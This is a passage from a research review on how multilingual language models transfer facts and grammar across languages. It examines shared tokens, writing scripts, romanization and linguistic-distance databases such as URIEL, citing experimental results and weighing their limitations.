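Without shared tokens, most of the models did little better than guessing. Which half of the tokens was shared made almost no difference for Spanish and German, but it mattered a lot for Arabic, even though each half made up only 8–10% of the Arabic text. Many of the tokens with similar meanings in Arabic and Chinese were English words used mid-sentence, so in pairs with different scripts, overlap partly measures how often people mix the languages.

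A test in which models answered questions about a passage gave a similar result. The Spanish score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell from 53 to 7 out of 100 without shared tokens. Neither task measures factual recall, since the passage or the sentences contain everything the model needs.

Grammar also seems to depend on shared tokens. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one language and then on English. The first language's text included sentences like "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", which show that a verb agrees with its subject and not with the nearest noun. The researchers removed such sentences from the English text.

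Seeing these sentences in German raised a model's accuracy on similar English sentences by 1.7 percentage points. The gain was 0.5 points for Japanese, where such sentences are rare, and 5.5 points when the first language was also English. The English-to-English transfer failed when Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the two sets of English text separate tokens.

### Changing the overlap: facts

Qi and colleagues suspected that models with larger vocabularies would be less consistent, because longer tokens leave languages fewer pieces to share. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) tested this on facts in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, using two similar models, XLM-R (about 250,000 tokens) and XLM-V (about 902,000). They took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ___", replaced the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages,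 and checked whether the model still ranked the same words highest for the gap.

XLM-V was slightly more consistent in every group of languages. For Arabic and Tamil names, XLM-R's agreement dropped sharply in its last layers, while XLM-V's rose. Ai and colleagues argue that shared pieces give XLM-R an early, superficial match that does not carry through to the answer. A whole token for "Tokyo" is also less ambiguous than "To" plus "kyo". The evidence is limited to one pair of separately trained models and questions mostly in English, but it counts against the idea that any shared fragment helps.

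von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, also found that better tokens matter. They trained 39 models with one billion parameters on one or two languages each, varying only the tokenizer. Every tokenizer had 64,000 tokens, but some had to cover 419 languages and others only two, which left more room for whole words.

To measure shared storage, von Rad and colleagues chose facts that a model answered correctly in both languages and whose answers were spelled differently. For each fact, they switched off the 100 neurons that mattered most in one language and measured how much less likely the correct answer became in the other. They divided this drop by the drop from switching off the other language's own top 100 neurons. For French and English, the ratio rose from 0.34 with the 419-language tokenizer to 0.56 with the two-language one. For Arabic and English, it rose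 from 0.10 to 0.33, but for Chinese there was no clear improvement.

Roughly half to two thirds of the effect remained after controlling for the models' better overall quality. The study did not vary vocabulary overlap directly. Longer tokens should, if anything, reduce the overlap between French and English, yet the models shared more factual knowledge between the two languages.

In experiments by Blum and colleagues, however, more overlap did help. They trained tiny models, with about two million parameters, on invented facts about births and deaths in two artificial languages. Names, cities and years were the same in both languages, but all other words were different. The models recalled more facts across languages when each token was a letter than when each token was a word. Putting the words of one language in capitals, so that the two languages shared fewer letter tokens, made recall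 worse. Blum and colleagues think shared tokens help here because they make the two languages harder to distinguish, not because they have the same meaning in both.

The most direct evidence on facts comes from Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They trained models from scratch on two languages and inserted 2,048 invented facts into the text, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted a straight-line model of accuracy:

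$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

Here *N*ₐ and *N*_B are the numbers of times the fact appeared in training in languages A and B, and the questions are in language A. The ratio β_B/βₐ is how much an exposure in B raises accuracy relative to an exposure in A. At 100%, exposures in B help as much as exposures in A, and at 0%, they don't help. The straight line is a simplification, because early exposures raise accuracy more than later ones.

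For English and Arabic, the ratio averaged over both directions was 0.9% for a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% for one with 7 billion. To test whether tokens were responsible, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their token IDs. The ratio was −2.6% for the smaller model and −1.5% for the larger one, both zero apart from noise. Grammar, culture and script were identical, so separate tokens were enough to stop the transfer.

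They then let the two copies share some of their tokens:

| Share of each vocabulary in common | Overlap by the formula | Value of reading a fact in the other copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, the most frequent | 0.01 | 59.9% |
| 8%, covering 69% of the text | 0.04 | 66.9% |
| 8%, covering 47% of the text | 0.04 | 51.7% |
| 64% | 0.47 | 89.0% |

The middle column is calculated from the vocabulary sizes, assuming a text long enough to contain every token. It shows that the formula is a crude measure of what helps transfer. An overlap of 0.01 is enough for more than half of the full effect, and two sets of tokens with the same overlap differ by 15 percentage points because one covers more of the text.

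These percentages would not apply to two real languages, because every token shared by the two copies of English has the same meaning in both. Gaber and colleagues therefore replaced Arabic words with English dictionary translations, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. For the smaller model, this raised the ratio from 0.9% to 12.6%, and the same replacement in Russian raised it from 1.9% to 23.3%. When they shuffled the dictionary, so that Arabic still used English tokens but with the wrong meanings, the ratio was 3.0%. When they spelled Arabic in Latin letters, it was −0.3%. Shared tokens therefore did little to increase shared factual knowledge unless they also had the same meaning in both languages.

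Even with a full dictionary, most of the possible transfer did not occur. Differences in grammar and the way the method handles names may be part of the reason. The method spells out any word not in the dictionary letter by letter, probably including the invented names. "Cultramive" would then have different tokens in the two languages, even though the words around it matched.

Facts can still transfer without shared tokens. When Gaber and colleagues swapped words between the two copies of English in 60% of documents, the ratio reached 71.8%, even though the copies had no tokens in common. Mixed text can evidently teach a model that two tokens mean the same thing. The same approach gave at most 2.2% for English and Arabic, but the models were small and had limited training. GPT-5 has a transfer score of about 79% on ECLeKTic, which includes Hebrew and Japanese. This suggests that much larger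 models can often connect names and words that share no tokens, although some of that score may come from facts that appeared in both languages in its training data.

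## Writing system

In ECLeKTic, Goldman and colleagues found that transfer scores for facts were much higher when the source and target languages had the same script. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, the lowest score was 23.5%, from Portuguese to Japanese, and the highest was 100%, from German to Indonesian, which both use the Latin script.

Seven of the 12 languages use the Latin script (English, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish), and transfer was high among all of them. Indonesian is the most informative because it is unrelated to the other six but did as well as them, both as a source and as a target. The two extreme scores are weaker evidence because they cover so few facts. The 23.5% is probably four facts out of 17, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

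Chinese and Japanese partly share a script, because Japanese combines Chinese characters with two scripts of its own. Facts transferred better between these two languages than from Japanese to the others. This may be partly because Chinese text usually keeps the characters of a Japanese person's name, sometimes in simplified form, whereas English text spells out the sound. China and Japan are also neighbours, so a model's training data may contain more of the same facts in both languages.

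Hindi is an exception. Facts learned in Hindi transferred well to the other 11 languages, even though none of them shares its script, Devanagari. The average transfer score from Hindi was 78.6%, well above the model's overall score of 65.0%, and transfer was especially strong to the Latin-script languages and Chinese. The average score for transfer into Hindi was only 59.6%.

Goldman and colleagues don't explain this asymmetry. Gemini's training data may have included some of the Hindi facts in English as well, since much writing about India is in English, even on subjects without an English Wikipedia article. Alternatively, Gemini may be better at answering questions in English or Chinese than in Hindi.

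### Separating script from language ability

The same problem affects the whole breakdown. Most of the Latin-script languages in ECLeKTic also have a lot of training text, so a model may do well in them for reasons unrelated to script. Bandarkar and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a regression, a statistical model that estimates each property's contribution while holding the others fixed.

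They used answers to ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo questions from five open reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer: Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.5-Air, GPT-OSS-120B and Olmo 3.1 32B. Each answer counts as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The regression predicts this value from the following properties:

- **Model and source language.** Some models know more than others, and the questions from some source languages are harder.
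- **Reading ability.** This is the model's accuracy in the language of the question on Belebele, the reading test that requires no factual recall.
- **Relationship between the languages.** Three yes-or-no variables record whether the source and target languages have the same script, belong to the same family, or are the same language.

The table shows how much each property changes the predicted accuracy, in percentage points:

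| Property | ECLeKTic | MultiLoKo |
|---|---|---|
| Reading ability, per 10 points on Belebele | +10.0 | +9.4 |
| Same script | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| Same family | not significant | not significant |
| Same language | not significant | not significant |
| GPT-OSS-120B instead of Qwen3-30B | +11.9 | +6.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B instead of Qwen3-30B | +6.1 | +9.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air instead of Qwen3-30B | +4.0 | not significant |
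| Qwen3-235B instead of Qwen3-30B | +3.8 | +3.1 |
| Other source language instead of English | −30.0 to −5.9 | up to +33.0 |

If a model reads Indonesian and Hebrew equally well, the regression predicts that it will answer a question about a Spanish fact correctly 12.1 points more often in Indonesian. Differences in reading ability can have a larger effect, because most Belebele scores lie between 50% and 90%. Qwen3-235B, the most accurate of the five models, has only a small advantage in the table because its higher reading scores already account for most of its lead.

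Asking in the source language itself brought no clear benefit beyond that of the shared script. Bandarkar and colleagues conclude that within a script, only a model's ability in the target language limits transfer. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they don't report the size of the non-significant effects, and a moderate advantage for the source language or for related languages remains possible. The script result doesn't depend on their choice of a linear model, since a logistic regression, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes, gave 12.4 and 13.7 points.

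A bigger limitation is that "same script" nearly always means "both Latin" in these data. In ECLeKTic, Chinese and Japanese are the only non-Latin pair that might count as sharing a script, since Hebrew, Hindi and Korean each have a script that no other language in the test uses. In MultiLoKo, every comparison between two languages involves English, so any shared script is Latin. The 12 to 13 points could therefore reflect an advantage specific to Latin script. It is unclear whether Russian and Bulgarian, or Arabic and Persian, would benefit as much from sharing a script.

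The effects of script and language family are also hard to separate in ECLeKTic. Hindi is the only language in the dataset whose script differs from that of its relatives, and Indonesian is the only one that shares a script with unrelated languages. MultiLoKo adds more cases, such as Farsi, which is distantly related to English but uses a different script.

The exact size of the effect is also uncertain. In a version of the regression with standardised variables, the intercept should equal average accuracy. For ECLeKTic the intercept is 45.2%, but the three larger models scored only 20.6% to 28.3% on ECLeKTic in the follow-up experiment, and Bandarkar and colleagues describe the other two models as weaker. The regression must therefore have used answers that were scored or selected differently. In the follow-up, the three larger models scored 6 to 7 points higher on same-script questions,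 before any adjustment.

### Giving the model the original name

If a model has learned a fact about a Serbian monastery from Serbian text, it has to recognise the monastery's name when the question is in English. To test how much this step matters, Bandarkar and colleagues wrote the opening words of the model's reasoning, which gave the most important name in the question as it appears in the source language. For comparison, they also used the same opening without the name.

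| Model | Different script, without name | Different script, with name | Same script, without name | Same script, with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 20.7% | 24.8% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.1% | 28.6% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6% | 24.7% | 30.1% | 31.2% |

On average, the name raised accuracy by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 points when they were the same. About a quarter of the same-script questions were in the source language, where the name was already in its original form. Excluding those questions would raise the same-script gain only to about 0.7 points.

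The name helps more across scripts, but most of the gap between same-script and cross-script questions remains. The gap fell from 6.6 to 4.1 points (38%) for Qwen3-235B, by 20% for GPT-OSS-120B, and by 13% for GLM-4.5-Air.

Other experiments found larger effects, including the one in which Piratla and colleagues left names in their original form. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash hints about each question, and its transfer score rose from 62.3% without a hint to 70.0% when they named the source language and 75.8% when they also gave the title of the Wikipedia article in that language. The title may have helped by identifying the topic as well as by restoring a name. Reasoning models may also gain less because they can work out some of the original names.

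Bandarkar and colleagues then tried to teach models to do that. They had Gemini write several hundred questions, each with a passage of reasoning about what the original name might be. For example, a Hungarian question about "Dzeelda" comes with reasoning that this is probably the video game *Zelda*. They rewrote the passages in each model's style and trained Qwen3-30B on 387 of them and GPT-OSS-120B on 599.

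Both models improved modestly, mostly on cross-script questions and in languages with little text. Since the training was not meant to add relevant facts, the gain suggests that the models already had some of the knowledge but had not connected it to the name. However, no comparison group was trained on another kind of reasoning, so some of the improvement could come from extra training in general.

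### Are the questions themselves less clear?

A simpler explanation is that questions translated between scripts are worse. An obscure place in Portugal may have no established Japanese spelling, so a translator has to invent one, and a reader may not be able to tell which place it refers to. Between Portuguese and Spanish, the translator can usually leave the name as it is. Unclear names would make cross-script questions harder even for a model that stored every fact in a form independent of language. Goldman and colleagues' annotators compared the less common combinations of languages through English, so they may have missed names that no longer matched the original.

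Bandarkar and colleagues accept that this could affect their regression, but argue that it can't explain the follow-up experiments, which measured how much the same questions improved. This reply is not convincing for the experiment with names. Giving the Portuguese name would clarify an ambiguous Japanese spelling, so the name should help more across scripts even if the objection is correct. The training experiment has the same weakness, since it taught the models to resolve unclear spellings.

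One way to reduce the ambiguity is to use names that people already write in both scripts. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) collected 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, each containing a person's usual name and another of their names, such as a pseudonym or birth name. Every name had an established spelling in both Devanagari and Latin letters. They asked models whether the two names in each pair belonged to the same person, changing only the script of the names.

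When the question was in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin letters but 8.5% in Devanagari. When the question was in English, it recognised 56.3% and 28.2%. The model almost never confused two different people in either script. A large script effect can therefore occur without ambiguous translation, although ambiguous translation may still contribute to the effect in ECLeKTic.

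Much of the difference arises because the model answers "yes" too rarely. Even in Devanagari, its scores for "yes" were still usually higher for matching names than for non-matching ones. Adding the same constant to every "yes" score raised its average accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs from 52.5% to 87.9%, so the model could evidently distinguish most of the pairs but set too high a threshold for "yes". A smaller part of the difference comes from a reduced ability to tell matching and non-matching names apart.

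Gopal and colleagues converted the Devanagari names to Latin letters with five automatic systems. This cut the average length from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, but it did not reliably improve the results. Only the established Latin spelling did, and the systems produced it for fewer than 5% of names. The results seem to depend on using a form of the name that was common in the training data. This would also explain why a shared script helps with facts, because the name in the question then usually keeps the spelling from the text in which the model learned the fact.

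The test only partly measures factual knowledge. Linking a pseudonym to a particular person can draw on such knowledge, but many of the paired names also resemble each other, and a simple program that compared only their letters and tokens reached 93.3% on the same pairs in Devanagari. The size of the script effect also depends on the model. Among models with 24 billion parameters, the Marathi gap was 25.8 points for Mistral Small and 6.9 for Sarvam-M, which its developers adapted for Indian languages. However, Sarvam-M also accepted many more false matches.

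### The same language in two scripts

Researchers can use languages with two scripts to change the script without changing the grammar, language family or meaning. Serbian is a particularly good case because its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic, and each letter in one script corresponds almost exactly to a letter or pair of letters in the other.

In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) wrote 30 Serbian sentences in both scripts and compared the internal states that the two versions produced in five Gemma 3 models. Karne used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal state into thousands of features, each ideally linked to a single idea, to find which features were active at the end of each sentence. Karne then calculated the overlap the same way as vocabulary overlap, with active features in place of tokens.

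| Comparison | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence in the two scripts | 0.58 |
| Sentence and its paraphrase in the same script | 0.54 |
| Sentence in one script, paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences in the two scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences in Serbian and English | 0.19 |

Changing the script altered the features slightly less than rewording the sentence did, even though the two scripts are tokenized completely differently. Meaning had a much clearer effect in larger models. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), feature overlap was 0.50 for the same sentence in both scripts and 0.42 for unrelated sentences. In the largest (27 billion), it was 0.65 and 0.21.

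Karne examined internal features but did not test whether the models could recall a fact equally well in both scripts, or whether they used the shared features to answer questions. Serbian is also a favourable case because models can train on a lot of ordinary Serbian text in either script.

Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, studied how a model chooses the script of its answer. They tested Llama and Aya Expanse models, mainly on Hindi and Arabic, which people often write informally in Latin letters. In the later layers, the models' internal states for a language's two scripts became increasingly easy to tell apart. Adding a fixed vector to these states made a model switch scripts while mostly keeping the meaning of its answer.

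Gurgurov and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B switch scripts by changing the output of five of its more than 1,000 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They recorded the five heads' output while the model processed Hindi in Devanagari, and inserted it while the model was answering a prompt in Latin letters. When they did this for every new token, the model switched to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. With only three heads, it never switched. The same method had a 77% success rate in the opposite direction.

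Latin script also seems to have a special role inside these models. When Llama 2 13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, pieces of the Latin spelling "kaduva" appeared in its intermediate predictions before the Devanagari letters did. Gurgurov and colleagues found Latin forms like these for several other scripts. Bandarkar's regression may therefore have measured an advantage of Latin script, but these experiments tested script choice and conversion, not factual recall.

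Rare names may explain why facts fail to transfer between scripts, even if models represent meaning similarly in both and choose the script of the answer late. Karne's sentences cover everyday subjects, so most of their words probably appeared in the model's training data in both scripts. An ECLeKTic question depends on a rare name that may have appeared in only one. A model could then process nearly all of the question correctly but fail to identify the person or thing it is about.

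Tests of performance in two scripts give less consistent results. *VakyArth* (2026) compares models' understanding of implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Average accuracy was 76.5% in the languages' usual scripts and 70.6% in Latin letters. The difference was 23.0 points for Qwen3-32B in Malayalam and zero for Command A in Hindi, and accuracy was slightly higher in Latin letters for two combinations of model and language.

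*Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (2026) tests models on image questions written in Punjabi, which uses the Gurmukhi script in India and the Arabic-based Shahmukhi script in Pakistan. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell by 20.4 points in Shahmukhi and hardly changed in Gurmukhi. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, falling from 93.9% to 59.5% in Gurmukhi while staying stable in Shahmukhi. These results suggest that a script effect found with one model and one way of prompting may not hold for another, although the tests do not measure factual recall.

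### Training on romanized text

Oji and colleagues suspect that the difference in script is one reason so little knowledge transferred from English to Persian in their experiment. Researchers can test this kind of explanation by romanizing a language (writing it in Latin letters) before training a model on it.

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) did this for grammar in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*. They trained small models on one language and later added English. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to a correct and an incorrect English sentence, with and without a translation of the correct sentence in front. For Arabic, Greek, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Thai, they trained one set of models on the original script and another on romanized text.

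With romanized text, the translation more often changed a wrong choice into a right one. Changes from right to wrong also rose, but not significantly, possibly because there were only seven languages. A common script therefore seems to strengthen the influence of sentences in one language on the model's grammatical choices in the other. But the translation was in the prompt, so the model did not have to retrieve it from its weights as it would a fact.

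Romanized text is less useful as a supplement to the original script. In *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on Polish and Ukrainian and on Hindi and Urdu, either in the original scripts only or with a romanized copy of all the text added. Romanizing raised the vocabulary overlap from 11.6% to 41.9% for Polish and Ukrainian, and from 10.4% to 93.0% for Hindi and Urdu. The second increase is partly artificial because the tokenizer for Hindi and Urdu contained few Latin tokens, so it often split romanized words into single letters.

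Liu and colleagues then had the models match Bible verses with their translations, both in the original scripts. Accuracy in matching Hindi verses to Urdu ones fell from 52.7% to 50.9% after the models were trained with the romanized copies, and accuracy in matching Urdu to Hindi fell from 44.9% to 40.0%. On another set of sentences, accuracy rose by about one percentage point or less. The copies had made the models' representations of Hindi and Urdu sentences more similar, but they did this for unrelated sentences as well as translations, which did not help the models tell the two apart.

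Accuracy on the Bible verses rose to 70.2% and 77.6% when the researchers added a training objective that pulled each sentence towards its own romanized copy and away from other sentences' copies. The romanized text could now link the two scripts, although the models had never seen a sentence labelled as a translation of another. But the improvement carried over inconsistently to other tasks, such as classifying texts by topic.

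Only one of the romanization experiments, by Gaber and colleagues, measures factual knowledge. In that experiment, Arabic written in Latin letters shared no more knowledge with English than Arabic in its own script did. This result may not hold for related languages, because romanized Arabic and English share many letter sequences but few words, while romanized Hindi and Urdu would share thousands of words with the same meanings. Sharing words in this way helped when Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic words with English ones.

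### Arabic training and Hebrew

Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about script in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained seven models, with between 4 and 671 billion parameters, on 4,800 reading questions in six Arabic dialects. They measured accuracy before and after training in three languages related to Arabic (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated ones (Japanese, Korean and French).

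The Hebrew and Arabic scripts are both abjads, which mainly represent consonants, and both run from right to left. If similar scripts helped transfer, Hebrew should have gained the most. It did in GPT-OSS-120B, rising from 41% to 85%, but French also rose, from 58% to 91%. In most of the other models, no language changed much. Low starting accuracy was the best predictor of improvement.

After adjusting for starting accuracy, Haj Ahmed and colleagues found that Hebrew gained 4.85 points more than the other languages, with a standard error of 4.16. They conclude that a shared script does not drive transfer. With the same adjustment, related languages gained 8.2 points less than unrelated ones.

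The design explains much of the apparent conflict with Bandarkar's regression. Arabic and Hebrew have the same type of script but different letters, so a tokenizer cannot give an Arabic word and a Hebrew word the same tokens. Under Bandarkar's definition, they have different scripts. None of the six test languages uses the Arabic script, so the experiment has no same-script pair. The estimate is also imprecise, because it is based on 100 Hebrew questions for each of seven models. A rough 95% interval runs from −3 to +13 points, which includes an effect as large as Bandarkar's.

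A second reason is that Haj Ahmed and colleagues used Belebele, which tests understanding of a passage, not recall of facts. The Arabic training added no facts that could help with these questions. It seems mainly to have taught the weaker models to answer in the required format. GPT-OSS-120B gained 33.5 points on average from the training, but it gained 41.0 points without any training when it could reason before answering.

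The result is therefore good evidence that practice on Arabic reading questions does not particularly help with Hebrew ones, but it has little bearing on whether a shared script helps a model recall facts. A more direct test would be to teach a model new facts in Arabic, as Guo and colleagues did with other languages, and then ask about them in Persian and Maltese. Persian shares most of its letters with Arabic but is unrelated to it, while Maltese is closely related to Arabic but uses the Latin script.

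## Family relationship, grammar and geography

Researchers can measure vocabulary overlap and script directly from text, but for relatedness, grammar and geography they need information about the languages themselves. Many take it from a database called URIEL. *URIEL and lang2vec* (Littell, Mortensen and colleagues, 2017) introduced this database, which merges several linguistic databases, and lang2vec, a tool for querying it.

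### How URIEL measures distance

URIEL describes each language with five main vectors:

| Vector | What each number records | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Descent | Whether the language belongs to a certain family or branch, such as Germanic | one per family or branch |
| Syntax | Whether it has a certain grammatical feature, such as subjects before verbs | 103 |
| Phonology | Whether its sound system has a certain feature | 28 |
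| Sound inventory | Whether it has any sound of a certain class, such as the "th" sounds of English | 158 |
| Location | How far it is from a fixed point on the globe | 299 |

Some of the syntactic features come from tables that linguists compiled, and others from a program that searched short prose descriptions for phrases such as "adjective before noun". A single point represents each language's location, which works better for Estonian than for English.

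Relatedness scores depend on how far two languages share a path down the family tree. German and Polish have a score of 0.14 out of 1 because they separate near the top of the Indo-European tree. Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025) point out in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* that some family trees have more levels than others, partly because linguists have documented them better. The same score can therefore mean different degrees of closeness in different families.

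Grammatical distance is a calculation on two vectors. Littell and colleagues give these four features for English, Malagasy and Kazakh, where an adposition is a word like "in" or "from":

| | Subject before verb | Subject after verb | Adposition before noun | Adposition after noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Malagasy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kazakh | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The cosine distance between two vectors *u* and *v* is

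$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

The numerator is the number of features that both languages have. English and Malagasy share one, since both put the adposition before the noun. The denominator is the product of the lengths of the two vectors, which are both √2, so the distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. English and Kazakh are also 0.5 apart. Malagasy and Kazakh share none of these features, so their distance is 1, the maximum.

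The precomputed distances in lang2vec follow a slightly different formula. Its documentation describes cosine distance, while URIEL's describes a distance based on the angle between the vectors. Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, recalculated the distances for every pair of 4,005 languages. The angle-based formula reproduced 93% of the syntactic distances to two decimal places, while cosine distance reproduced only 24%. For example, English and Malagasy are 60 degrees apart, which URIEL divides by 90 to get 0.67. Both formulas rank language pairs in the same order, so the choice matters little for most purposes.

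### Gaps in the data

Missing values are a bigger problem. Toossi and colleagues found that 43% of the languages in URIEL have no syntactic data, 73% have no phonological data, and 31% have no data on grammar or sounds at all. URIEL still gives distances for all of them. Replacing each missing value with 0, and each completely empty vector with a vector of 1s, best reproduced these distances.

Suppose URIEL had no record of where Kazakh puts its adpositions. Kazakh's vector would become (1, 0, 0, 0), and its angular distance from English would fall from 0.67 to 0.50. A language with the same word order as English but the same gap in its record would also be 0.50 from English, when the distance should be zero. A language with no data would be 0.50 from English, Malagasy and Kazakh, and two such languages would look identical.

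These errors affect well-known languages too. *URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original database puts Croatian and Serbian, which have nearly the same grammar, 0.71 apart in syntax, further than English and French at 0.46. Littell and colleagues report that none of their sources had syntactic data for Slovak, so under the rule above, Slovak's distance from Czech would depend only on how many 1s Czech has. Blaschke and colleagues found a separate fault in lang2vec, which gives some languages the maximum distance from every other language.

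One remedy is to impute, or estimate, the missing values. Littell and colleagues predicted each one from the ten most similar languages, judged by descent, location and known features. When they tested this method on known values they had hidden, 92.93% of the predictions were right. But imputation makes relatedness, geography and grammar harder to tell apart. If URIEL fills in missing Slovak values from Czech because the two languages are relatives and neighbours, their grammatical distance partly measures descent and location.

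Khan and colleagues revised the database as URIEL+, adding data from five sources and raising the number of languages with syntactic data from 2,269 to 3,730. Their software calculates distances on request, leaves out pairs with no data in common unless the user chooses imputation, and gives each distance a confidence score. The score depends on how many values are missing, how well the sources agree, and how accurate the imputation method is. Croatian and Serbian are now 0.00 apart in syntax, and the software gives no distance for their sounds.

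Even after these additions, 87% of the values are missing. Khan and colleagues tested three imputation methods by hiding a fifth of the known values. The best was right 88.75% of the time, compared with 80.24% for filling in the average. Accuracy is probably lower for values that are actually missing, since many belong to poorly documented languages. Khan and colleagues also compared URIEL+ distances with those linguists had worked out for 20 language pairs in Central and South America. The rank correlation was 0.19, against −0.05 for the original URIEL, and the difference was not statistically significant.

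### Correlations with consistency

Qi and colleagues used lang2vec's ready-made similarities and correlated them with RankC, their consistency score:

| Model | Languages | Relatedness | Geography | Syntax | Phonology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-3b | 53 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| mT5-large | 53 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 53 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| mT5-large | 17 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
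| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 17 | 0.42 | 0.34 | −0.04 | −0.09 |

Across 53 languages, relatedness accounts for 8–16% of the variation in consistency between language pairs, geography and syntax for 2–5% each, and vocabulary overlap for about 40%. Similarity in sound makes no difference, as expected for models that learn only from text.

The correlations with syntax are not significant for 17 languages but highly significant for 53. For mT5-large, the two results are compatible, because the correlation of 0.12 across the smaller set's 136 pairs has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.28, which includes the 0.20 from the larger set. The larger set also makes weak correlations look more certain than they are, because each language appears in 52 pairs, so one language with unusual answers affects many of them.

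Relatedness and geography have weaker correlations in the larger set. Qi and colleagues suggest that the data on lesser-known languages are noisy, and the faults in URIEL make this likely. The 53 languages include Croatian, Serbian and Slovak. Such noise weakens the correlations for grammar but not for vocabulary overlap, which Qi and colleagues measured on actual text, so the comparison is somewhat biased against grammar.

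A rough calculation suggests that noise doesn't explain the whole difference. Blaschke and colleagues measured grammatical similarity from two databases, leaving out missing values, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.61. If both were equally noisy measures of the same thing, using either one would shrink a true correlation by about a fifth, so the observed 0.22 for XLM-RoBERTa-large would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.28. The ready-made distances are probably noisier, but they would have to be much noisier to hide a correlation as strong as the one for vocabulary.

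### Shared words or shared subjects

Qi and colleagues argue that relatedness matters mainly because related languages share many words. Vocabulary overlap predicts consistency better than relatedness does, and syntactic similarity predicts it less well. If similar grammar were the reason, syntactic similarity should predict consistency about as well as relatedness does.

This argument is plausible, but it rests only on comparing the sizes of correlations. Researchers could test it further. If relatedness affected consistency only through shared tokens, and the relationships were linear, the correlation between relatedness and consistency would equal the correlation between relatedness and overlap multiplied by the correlation between overlap and consistency. The correlation between relatedness and overlap would then be 0.28/0.63, or 0.44, for XLM-RoBERTa-large and 0.66 for BLOOM-3b. A lower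 value would mean that relatedness also affects consistency in some other way. Qi and colleagues publish both scores for all 53 languages but don't report how they correlate.

The regression by Bandarkar and colleagues, which found no significant effect of language family after allowing for script, gives the argument some weak support.

The rival explanation is that speakers of related languages often live near each other, so the model's training text contains many of the same facts in each language. Zhao and colleagues measured how much mBERT's correct answers overlap between languages, and found more overlap between languages from the same region, such as Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese. They attribute this to shared culture and vocabulary. They also measured recall in XLM-R, but did the regional comparison on mBERT.

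Indonesian and Malay are so closely related that their overlap is weak evidence about the effect of geography. Vietnamese is a better example because it is unrelated to either. However, all three use the Latin script, and mBERT answers unusually well in Indonesian, which raises Indonesian's overlap with other languages regardless of region.

Zhao and colleagues also identified the 50 neurons most distinctively active when mBERT recalled a fact, compared them between languages, and found no consistent regional boundaries. This result would be expected if mBERT's answers match in neighbouring languages because its training text contained the same facts in each, since the answers would then match without any shared storage. The evidence is weak, though, because an active neuron does not necessarily store the fact, and some facts did show a regional pattern. For the question of where William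 Pitt the Younger had worked, activity was similar between English and German, and between Indonesian and Malay, but differed between the two pairs.

Afrikaans helps to separate the effects of descent and geography, because most speakers of Dutch, its closest major relative, live on another continent. mBERT recalled 12.05% of facts in Afrikaans, although the Afrikaans Wikipedia is small. Zhao and colleagues found no source passage there for about three quarters of these facts, so similar articles in Afrikaans do not seem to explain most of the correct answers. Some will be guesses based on names, but the rest more likely come from words Afrikaans shares with Dutch or English than from shared geography.

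Ai and colleagues also report an effect of geography. In their test with foreign names in English sentences, European names gave more consistent results than non-European ones. Results were also more consistent for Indo-European languages than for other families, and for Latin-script languages than for other scripts. Script made the largest difference in two of the three types of model. In the third, which includes mT5, geography, family and script all made little difference.

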